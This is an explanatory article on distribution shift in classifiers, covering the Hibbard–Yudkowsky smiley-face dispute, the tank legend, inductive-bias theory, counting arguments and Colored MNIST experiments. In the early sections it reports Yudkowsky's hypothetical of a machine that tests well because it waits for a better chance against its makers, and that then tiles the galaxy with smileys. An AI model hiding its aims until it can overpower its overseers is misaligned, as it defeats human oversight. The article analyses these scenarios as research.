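# Distribution shift as a hidden failure: why a classifier that passes its tests can fail on new inputs

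## The smiley-face example and the terms needed to discuss it

Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of cases a machine-learning system learned from and the mix it encounters in use. Classifiers are the simplest systems in which to study it. They assign a label to an input, such as "smile" or "frown" to a photograph of a face. Engineers collect examples, label them correctly, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing the decision rule themselves. They then measure its accuracy on further examples from the same collection. A good score is strong evidence about how the classifier will perform on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of input. A classifier can therefore pass every test its builders ran and still fail on those other kinds.

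An example from the early literature on AI safety is a classifier trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people, then shown a tiny smiley icon. The icon has the same upturned mouth as the smiling photographs, but no person is smiling. The example came out of a dispute between Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In much of the dispute, the two men were answering different questions.

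### From happy faces to tiny smileys

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, looked for a way for people to live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He rejected fixed laws of conduct, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the results of that learning into more complex machines as basic values, so that these machines were rewarded by human happiness and punished by human unhappiness. Hibbard warned against reducing the values to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might count the deaths of unhappy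 people as an improvement.

Yudkowsky's objection concerned an earlier step, the recogniser itself. He raised it on 29 May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology, and Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted it and answered the next day. The example did not yet involve smileys. Yudkowsky wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a value defined by happy faces and voices, and so would a euphoria drug. He added that the design would appear to work for as long as the machine lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. In the first case, the machine hides nothing and tests well because the situation that would reveal the problem has not come up, which is all that distribution shift requires. In the second, it tests well because it is waiting for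 a better chance, which requires a planner with a model of its opponents.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had described a reflex, which is not intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that a baby's simple values about warmth, milk and smiles grow into a rich set of values about its mother. He also pointed out, correctly, that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of a value in terms of observable things, which Yudkowsky would hardly have disputed.

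Yudkowsky (2008) replaced the mannequins with smileys in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had circulated in draft by June 2006. He used Hibbard's proposal as his example of a technical failure, meaning code that runs as written but does not do what its author believes it does. He argued that the proposal could fail this way because more than one model can fit the same data. He asked whether a network that had learned to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class as a smiling face. If it would, and a superintelligent machine had that network for its values, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

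The chapter also explains why nobody would notice in time. While the machine is weak, it can produce inputs that count as smiles only by making people smile, which is what its makers want. Once it is strong, it can manufacture other inputs that count as smiles. Yudkowsky called this kind of failure especially dangerous because the system seems to work in one context and then fails when the context changes.

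### The tank story

Yudkowsky told an older story alongside the smiley-face example. The US Army wanted a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, with connection strengths that are adjusted during training) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the other half, and it classified all 100 remaining photographs correctly. The Pentagon then tried it on its own photographs, where it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

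The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found no first-hand source for any of them. The details vary between versions. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the feature that distinguishes the tank pictures is cloud, shadow, time of day or badly developed film. The tank pictures are sunny in some versions and cloudy in others. Jeff Kaufman searched separately in *Detecting Tanks* and found a candidate for the original dataset, but he had to drop it because a version of the story was already in print in 1992.

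Branwen's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky by email in 2013 that some fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He had stood up and suggested that it was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a recogniser for tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the reports. Branwen doubts that the system could have relied on overall brightness, because the group's image processing removed it.

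Yudkowsky also cautioned that the tank story may be apocryphal. In a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a reprint of part of the chapter, he wrote that he could find no first-hand report of it, but he maintained that failures of this type are a real concern in building neural networks. In a comment printed with the reprint, the philosopher Colin Allen said he had heard the story more than 25 years before. He compared Yudkowsky's warnings to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is hard to fault but doesn't help in practice.

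A better anecdote comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, who worked on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich concluded that specimens should be photographed in random order, even when researchers don't know what problem this will prevent.

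Branwen also concludes that problems of this kind are real but neither very common nor very serious, and that badly chosen goals deserve more worry. Because this is a claim about frequency, even true anecdotes cannot confirm or refute it.

### Telling apart and sorting

Hibbard (2006) objected as soon as he read the draft chapter. In *Re: Two draft papers*, dated 5 June 2006, he wrote that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, that he had since replaced the 2001 design, and that Yudkowsky was assuming an incompetent version of it. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognize human expressions better than people do and will "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) argues that Yudkowsky's scenario requires a machine clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley from a human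 face. Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn that distinction if someone trains them to.

The remark about training is true, and it supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hibbard's. An ordinary network will very likely learn to reject icons if its training set includes a few thousand of them labeled "not a smile". But somebody has to think of icons first, and the example is about inputs that nobody thought to include.

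Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction in two emails. In the first, on 6 June 2006, he argued that a network's size makes no difference, since even one as big as a galaxy could have learned the same rule about the weather from the same tank photographs. The result looks foolish only to someone who already has the intended rule in mind. In the second, on 12 June, he distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, because they are different strings of ones and zeros and a test for equality is enough. Sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile" is a different task, because a picture does not come with its label attached and the number of possible ways to sort all pictures is astronomically large.

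He illustrated this with a toy dataset. The training examples are three human smiles, marked plus, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked minus. The system then receives eighteen new items: two human smiles, three smileys, and thirteen other things, including galaxies and nanofactories. It could put only the two human smiles in the plus class, or it could include the three smileys as well. Both sortings are consistent with all fifteen training examples, and they agree on fifteen of the eighteen new items. Nothing in the new items shows which sorting is correct, so whatever favours the intended one has to be in the system already, from its training data or from the way it learns.

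This refutes the claim that the scenario contradicts itself, but it does not show that the network would choose the sorting with the smileys. Hibbard gave a serious reply on this point in his last message (2006), on 15 June. He observed that people agree very widely on what counts as a human being, and that such agreement is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to sort as they do. He also accepted Yudkowsky's proposal to say that the system classifies "in the same way humans do", rather than that it recognises as accurately as humans.

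Hibbard is right that a machine could learn that people do not regard an icon as a happy person, because a system good enough at predicting people would predict this. But in the 2001 design, that knowledge never reaches the part of the system that assigns the reward, because the engineers fix the recogniser before the machine becomes clever. In Hibbard's 2004 revision, the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by human agreement. This is an improvement, but the system must now recognise agreement, and Yudkowsky's counterexample was tiny molecular loudspeakers that chirp approval, which the system could mistake for human agreement. He also doubted that correction would arrive in time. Nobody corrects a weak machine about smileys because it cannot produce them in bulk, and by the time it can, a few human frowns count for little against the smileys.

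The two men were arguing about what could happen, and neither reported training a smile classifier and showing it an icon. Writers later returned to the argument in much the same terms, for instance in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

### Three questions

A good deal of the quarrel goes away once one separates three questions.

- **The label question:** what label does this classifier give the icon? This is a question of fact about one trained system. Anyone who has the system can show it an icon and read off the output.
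- **The purpose question:** what label is right? That depends on what the classifier is for. A program that finds cheerful pictures for greeting cards should accept the icon. A program that measures whether people are happy should not.
- **The search question:** what happens if something powerful looks for inputs that the classifier scores highly, or makes them? Here the icon is only one candidate among all possible inputs.

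These questions can have different answers, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others. A camera that mistakes a smiley on a T-shirt for a smile only takes a picture a moment too early, because nothing is searching for inputs that the classifier scores highly. A classifier may also reject every icon anyone shows it and still give its highest score to some pattern that no one has ever seen. Hibbard answers the label question when he expresses confidence that a good recogniser would reject smileys. Yudkowsky's toy dataset is about the gap between the label question and the purpose question, and his tiled galaxy also depends on the search question.

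### Terms, on the smile example

Here x is an input, in this case a picture, and y is its correct label. The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, together with how often it yields each kind of case, such as children, glasses, dim light or broad grins. Formally, it assigns a probability P(x, y) to every pair of picture and label. Inputs from that source are *in-distribution*, and inputs from a different one are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. A smiley icon is OOD for a classifier trained only on portrait photographs.

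*Ordinary training* means choosing the rule with the lowest average error on the training examples, and is also called empirical risk minimisation. A *held-out test* uses examples from the same source that the engineers kept back. It detects overfitting, where a program has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. If a smile classifier gets 960 of 1,000 held-out photographs right, its true accuracy on photographs from that source is probably within about 1.2 percentage points of 96%. This guarantee does not extend to other sources. *Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about further draws from barrel A, but they are informative about barrel B only to the extent that the two barrels are alike. Branwen noticed that some versions of the tank story get this wrong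 by having the network fail on the held-out photographs, which would be overfitting. In Yudkowsky's version, the network passes that test and fails only on photographs from another source.

The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the system to use, here a person's smile. A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A *shortcut rule* is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature and still scores well in-distribution.

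Suppose a classifier labels a face as smiling whenever it shows teeth. In this invented example, half the people in the training photographs are smiling, and 95% of the smilers and 3% of the frowners show their teeth. The rule is then right 96% of the time on both the training set and the held-out test. In a collection of old family portraits where half the people are smiling, but only half of the smilers and 10% of the frowners show their teeth, accuracy drops to 70%. The rule was always wrong on closed-mouth smiles, but the average accuracy hid this because they make up just 2.5% of the training photographs. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst, would have been zero from the start, but it can be computed only after someone has defined the groups.

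The teeth rule gets 4% of the examples wrong, so ordinary training can still reduce the error by finding a different rule. In the smiley case, however, "an upturned curve below two dark spots" may fit every photograph in the set, as does "a person smiling". The two rules disagree only about things like icons, masks and dolls, and the set contains none of these, so training error can't distinguish between them. Which rule the classifier learns then depends on the *inductive bias* of the learning method, which is whatever leads it to one rule rather than others that fit the same data: the structure of the network, the procedure that adjusts it, and anything it learned earlier from other data.

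A *stress test* is a test on cases chosen because they differ from the training data in a known way. For example, a smile classifier could be tested on a few hundred icons and masks. A *natural shift* comes from collecting new real data, such as photographs from another country or decade, rather than from an experimenter blurring pictures or pasting in new backgrounds.

### Three ways for the distribution to change

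The probability P(x, y) can change in different places, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The classifier learned from studio portraits and now receives phone snapshots taken at night. Statisticians call this **covariate shift**: the distribution of pictures, P(x), changes, while the probability of a label given the picture, P(y | x), stays the same because what counts as a smile has not changed. The intended rule would be right for both kinds of picture, but training may have found a shortcut instead.

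**The frequency of the labels changes.** Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of smiles and 95% of non-smiles, and its training photographs held equal numbers of each. When it outputs "smile" for photographs like these, it is right 95% of the time. A passport office then runs it on applicants' photographs, of which 2% show a smile. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, but an output of "smile" is now right only about 28% of the time, because the unsmiling faces it mislabels outnumber the smiles it correctly identifies. This is called label shift. P(y), the frequency of each label, changes, but P(x | y), the look of smiling and unsmiling faces, stays the same. Label shift is the easiest of these changes to correct, because anyone who knows the new frequencies can adjust the classifier's probabilities by arithmetic, without retraining it.

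**The relation of input to label changes.** Suppose the label is "happy", as Hibbard wanted, and the training photographs come from birthday parties, where most people who smile are happy. The classifier is then used on photographs of shop staff whose employer requires them to smile. Their faces may look identical to those in the training photographs, but the right label is often different. P(y | x) has changed, which is called concept shift. No classifier whose only input is the face can be right in both places, because the same picture needs a different label in each. It would need more input, such as where the person is standing.

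The smiley icon is an extreme case of changed inputs. Night-time snapshots overlap with studio portraits, so some of what the classifier learned about one applies to the other. A source of portrait photographs never produces an icon, so there is no data to support the claim that the relation of picture to label "stays as it was" for icons. The right label for an icon has to be determined from the classifier's purpose.

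## What theory says training data can and cannot settle

### Four rules that fit the same portraits

If we describe a picture only by whether it shows a real human face and whether it contains an upturned mouth curve, there are four kinds of input. Smiling people have both properties, unsmiling people have only the face, smiley icons have only the curve, and frowning icons and boats have neither. A smile classifier trained only on portraits gets labels for the two kinds with a face. The training data doesn't determine the labels for the other two kinds. Each could have either of two labels, so four rules fit the training data perfectly.

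| Rule for "smile" | Smiling person | Unsmiling person | Smiley icon | Frowning icon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A face and a curve | yes | no | no | no |
| A curve | yes | no | yes | no |
| A curve, or no face | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A curve on faces, no curve elsewhere | yes | no | no | yes |

A million more portraits would not eliminate any of these rules, and no held-out test made of portraits can distinguish between them. One labelled smiley icon and one labelled frowning icon would eliminate all but one. The portraits fit the last two rules as well as they fit the first, even though the last two look absurd to a person.

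Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), made the same argument with an improved version of the toy dataset from his emails to Hibbard. The training set now has three human smiles marked plus, and four human frowns, two cats, a boat and a car marked minus. The frowns rule out "any human face", which also fitted the email version because it contained no unsmiling people. The cats, the boat and the car have neither property, so they eliminate the last two rules in the table. The two remaining rules match the two sortings he compared in the emails, one with the smileys in the plus class and one with them outside it.

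Yudkowsky counted the possible concepts for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. If a concept is any division of those images into positive and negative, there are 2^(2^65536) concepts. Each labelled image halves the number still compatible with the data. A learner with no inductive bias would have to see every possible image, because exactly half of the remaining concepts label any unseen image positive. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples, is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

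Sometimes even the people who supply the labels have not decided which label is right. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that learns from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. It could not learn from those pictures whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody then was on life support and the question did not affect any of the labels.

### What a good test score guarantees

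Statistics gives a guarantee about further inputs from the same source. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it classifies n independent examples correctly is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A classifier that makes no errors on 1,000 held-out portraits therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below about 0.3% on portraits from that source. This guarantee holds for all four rules in the table, including the two that classify a smiley icon as a smile.

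Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what anyone can still prove when a classifier learns in one setting, the source, and works in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main result is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

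Source error is the error rate on the training distribution. The divergence, d, depends on how often two rules that the learning method could produce disagree with each other. The rate of disagreement can differ between source and target, and the largest difference over all pairs of rules is ½ d, which lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single available rule achieves. It is large when no available rule works well in both, as with the party guests and the shop staff whose identical smiles need different labels.

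The proof compares the learned rule with the best joint rule, the one that achieves λ. On the target, the learned rule's error is at most the joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the one on the source by at most ½ d. The disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of the rules' error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

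Engineers can estimate d without any target labels, essentially by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier fails, the two settings are close in the ways this family of rules can detect. Engineers cannot measure λ this way because it depends on the correct target labels, so they have to assume that some rule works in both settings.

If the source is portraits and the target is smiley icons, "a face and a curve" and "a curve" never disagree on a portrait and always disagree on an icon, so ½ d takes its maximum value of 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate on icons is at most 100%. λ is zero because some rule is right on both portraits and icons, but training may not have found that rule. If the target is instead the same portraits with 1% icons mixed in, ½ d is at most 0.01, and the bound becomes useful because it limits the rise in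 overall error to one percentage point. A classifier can stay within that limit and still get every icon wrong. The bound does not predict failure, since it describes the worst case and a classifier may do far better.

### Why simple rules tend to win

If several rules fit the training data, which one the network learns depends on the learning method. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces the training error. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which rule this method learns when part of the input space never appears in training. In their basic case, some property is the same in every training example, as "real human face" is in a set of portraits.

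Their result applies directly to the table. Write f for face and c for curve, each +1 if present and −1 if absent, and let an output of +1 mean "smile". The four rules, in the order of the table, become these formulas:

- ½(f + c + fc − 1)
- c
- ½(1 − f + c + fc)
- fc

Only the second formula has no product term. For three simple kinds of model, Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the formula with the least weight on high-degree terms, which are products of many inputs. They observed the same tendency in experiments with Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In this example, that formula is c, the rule that accepts the smiley icon. Adding the cats and the boat to the training set does not help, because c fits them too.

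In one example, a network is trained to predict the majority vote of three people from records in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. The lowest-degree formula is right on every combination in the records. But if voters 1 and 2 both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, the formula outputs yes, although the majority voted no.

These theorems assume that the model receives the properties as clean binary inputs, but an image classifier receives pixels. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) showed in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that even a modest change, to integer inputs with more than two values, can stop Transformers and one of the simple models from learning the lowest-degree rule. The theorems therefore show that a learning method can favour the curve rule even when the data contain no errors, but they do not show that an image classifier will.

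The broader pattern is called simplicity bias. Trained networks tend to compute simple functions where more complex ones would fit equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The networks' outputs depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was replaced. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. But the 2026 paper also reports that networks do learn the photograph half, even though it doesn't affect their output. This becomes visible when one keeps only the strongest components of what they have learned.

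Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the idea into a formula by treating learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number of training examples times the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. A simple shortcut has a low fixed cost and a higher cost per example. The intended rule becomes cheaper overall once the training set is larger than

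(extra bits to describe the intended rule) ÷ (bits it saves per example).

The previous section described a classifier that labels a face as smiling whenever it shows teeth. Encoding its errors takes about 0.24 bits per photograph. If the intended rule took 12,000 more bits to describe, an invented figure, it would give the shorter total description after about 50,000 photographs. The curve rule makes no errors on portraits, so replacing it with the intended rule would save no bits per portrait, and no number of portraits would justify the longer description.

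To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks on a variant of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, and recorded the dataset size at which the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because with very large training sets the networks switched from the digit's shape to watermarks that predicted the label better, but only in the training environments. The description lengths came from measuring how quickly such networks learn each feature separately, so "simple" here means quick for this kind of network to learn, which may not be what a person would call simple.

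*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature before the intended one early in training. The strength of the spurious feature, multiplied by (2α − 1), must exceed the strength of the intended feature, where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the network learns it first when it is more than about 11% stronger than the intended feature.

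The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments, also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, which computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, with a newer optimiser called Muon. The task was to recognise digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit more successfully when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright because it learned both features at once. In the mathematical model of *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), computing each adjustment from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours the intended feature. That model assumes that a network contains separate parts for different features. Networks tend to prefer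 simple rules, but which rule counts as simple depends on the network, the data and the training procedure together.

### Shortcuts without a simplicity advantage

A classifier can come to use a spurious feature even when that feature is no simpler than the intended one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, on tasks that rule out the usual explanations for this failure. In these tasks, the intended feature determines the label perfectly and a linear rule can use it, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. The paper illustrates the problem with cows and camels, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

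In the simplest version, shape and background each take two values, so every example is one of four points on a plane. The classifier that separates cows from camels with the widest margin gives the background no weight, however strongly it correlates with the animal. The paper identifies two reasons why real classifiers still use the background.

One reason a classifier relies on the background is geometric. In real image data, larger training sets require larger weights to separate the classes by a fixed margin, probably because they contain more hard cases. The exceptions (cows on sand, camels on grass) form a small group, so small weights are enough to separate them by shape. A classifier can therefore use the background for the majority and a little shape for the exceptions, with smaller total weights than if it used shape for everything. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the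 exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the background then lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. As the exceptions disappear, r goes to zero and this minimum approaches 1, which is enough for a changed background to reverse the output. With portraits and smileys there are no exceptions, since every upturned curve in the training set belongs to a smiling person.

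The other cause is statistical and comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same influence, so if 90% of animals appear on their usual background, the first adjustments increase the weight on the background. Later adjustments would remove that weight, but they shrink as the errors shrink. The background's share of the output therefore falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000. To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers started with a balanced dataset and copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks then relied more on the spurious feature, even though copying examples does not change the geometry of the data.

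When a task of this kind has neither skew, the linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature. The proof does not extend to deep networks or harder tasks. In one experiment, the researchers tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and a few green, then tested on green pictures only. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points or more. A search for correlated features would miss this problem, because the tint was not correlated with the animal.

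### Attraction, adoption and failure

A classifier that gives weight to a spurious feature will not necessarily fail on new inputs. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) separates giving weight to the feature from failing, using a model small enough to solve exactly. Each input has one intended feature and one shortcut feature. The features and the label each take the value +1 or −1. A feature's correlation with the label is twice its accuracy minus one, so a feature that matches the label 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8. The intended feature's correlation, γ, is the same everywhere, but the shortcut's can differ between training and use.

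| What happens | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training pulls the classifier towards the shortcut | shortcut's training correlation is above 0 |
| The classifier adopts the shortcut and ignores the intended feature | shortcut's training correlation is above γ |
| Having adopted it, the classifier does worse in use than the intended rule | shortcut's correlation in use is below γ |
| Having adopted it, the classifier does worse than guessing | shortcut's correlation in use is below 0 |

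When the intended feature predicts the label perfectly (γ = 1) and the shortcut does not, training still gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the intended feature. The classifier therefore makes no errors, even on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label has reversed.

Li also works through a case in which the intended feature is noisy, with γ at 0.55, and the shortcut's training correlation is 0.80. The intended rule is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, so ordinary training adopts the shortcut. If the shortcut's correlation in use is 0.70, the classifier is right 85% of the time and beats the intended rule, but if the correlation is −0.30, it is right only 35% of the time. A held-out test from the training distribution gives 90% in both cases because they differ only in the shortcut's correlation in use, which that test doesn't measure.

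The model has two binary features with independent noise, and Li presents the simulations as checks on the theorems, not as evidence about real systems. The reassuring result for γ = 1 also depends on the intended feature being a single clean number. In the cow and camel tasks it is spread over many numbers, and classifiers fail even though the intended feature is perfect. In the smiley case both correlations equal 1 in training, which is the boundary of Li's model. The two weights are then equal, so an input on which the features disagree scores exactly zero, and something outside the model would have to break the tie.

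### Does the size of the count matter?

Yudkowsky's argument from 2^(2^65536) resembles what people in AI safety now call a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Writers have used it to argue that training will probably give an advanced AI system goals its makers did not intend.

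Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They took a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 input-output tables match all 992 examples. Almost all of these tables give wrong answers to most other problems, yet the trained network does well on problems it has not seen. Networks can represent bad rules, so an inability to do so does not explain this success. In an experiment the essay describes, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training set and fail elsewhere. These "poisoned" networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training from the same examples reached 98.5%.

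They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability unless there is a reason not to. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would make every event 50% likely.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give better evidence for the same view in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used a problem with only 128 possible inputs and a yes-or-no output for each. After training on 64 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, but trained networks do much better when the true function is simple. The number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity, but the probability that a network with random internal settings computes any particular function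 roughly halves, so the two effects roughly cancel. When the researchers changed the initial settings to weaken this bias towards simple functions, the networks generalised markedly worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average one.

In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting replied that one should count settings of the network's internal numbers rather than functions. A simple function leaves many of those numbers free, so far more settings produce it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) supports this. In its estimates, poisoned networks occupy a smaller volume in the space of settings than networks that generalise well. With settings counted instead, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalise. But another commenter objected that the conclusion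 then comes from the weight given to each function, and the counting adds little.

Later readers of *Magical Categories* made a similar complaint. The essay ridicules the idea of getting a chess program by training a neural network on won and lost games, but Stockfish, a leading chess program, now uses a neural network trained on board positions. The raw count does not predict what a trained network will do. But Yudkowsky concluded from it only that inductive bias determines the outcome, and the random learner in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues supports this conclusion.

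The claim that portraits cannot settle the label of an icon also holds, because it requires only two rules that a real network might plausibly learn and that agree on every portrait but disagree on icons, not an astronomical number of them. The critics' measurements do not test this claim, because their unseen addition problems and the other 64 inputs came from the same source as the training examples. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which learned patterns gain influence in out-of-distribution situations.

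A bias towards simple rules excludes the absurd candidates, including the last two in the table, but the simplest remaining rule may not be the intended one. "A curve" is simpler than "a face and a curve" on the measure used by Abbe and colleagues. That is a stronger reason for concern about the icon than any count, but it isn't decisive, because "a person smiling" may be the easier rule for a network that has already learned from varied pictures. Marty and colleagues suggest that such earlier training can make complex rules easier to learn.

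If the critics are right and inductive bias leaves, say, a thousand serious candidate classifiers, engineers could single out one with about ten labelled examples, provided each example rules out half of those remaining. They would still have to know which examples to choose.

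## Experiments that plant a misleading cue and try to train it away

Researchers who plant a misleading feature in the data know which examples will show whether a network relies on it. They decide how often the feature agrees with the label in training, train a network, and test it on examples where the two disagree. They can also change only the rate of agreement. If accuracy then changes, they know the cause, which they rarely do with data collected for another purpose.

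### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made the best-known dataset of this kind, Colored MNIST, from a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured every digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

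Ordinary training pools the two training sets. If they are the same size, colour is right 85% of the time in the pool. Colour and shape make their errors independently, so the images divide up like this:

| | Pooled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape right | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

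Colour and shape predict different labels for 32.5% of the training images, and colour is right on about two thirds of those. Given both features, the most accurate rule on the training set is to follow colour whenever the two disagree, which means ignoring shape. In the test set they disagree on 70% of the images, and shape is right on nearly all of those.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A rule based only on colour would score 85% and 10%, so the network used little else. The extra 2.4 points in training probably come from memorising individual images. A network trained only on greyscale copies was able to learn the digit shapes, scoring 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test, so access to colour lowered test accuracy by 56 percentage points.

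Ordinary training found close to the best rule for the data it received. On held-out data from the same two sets, the colour rule would have scored ten points higher than the shape rule. In the two-feature model from the previous section, shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and colour has 0.7 in training and −0.8 in the test, which is the case where the classifier does worse than guessing. The 25% label noise gives colour its advantage. Without the noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network would rely on colour only for some other reason, such as the two that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed.

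### Looking for the correlation that stays the same

The training data did contain a clue that colour was unreliable, since colour's accuracy differs between the two training sets (90% against 80%) while shape's does not. Pooling the sets discards that clue. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely shuffle their data so that training and test examples match, which erases the information about which correlations vary from source to source. They proposed a method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which keeps the sources apart as separate "environments", such as photographs from different countries, and learns only what holds in all of them.

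IRM treats a classifier as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a final classifier w turns the features into a label. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss (a graded measure of error) in environment e, the objective is:

minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over all training environments, subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them

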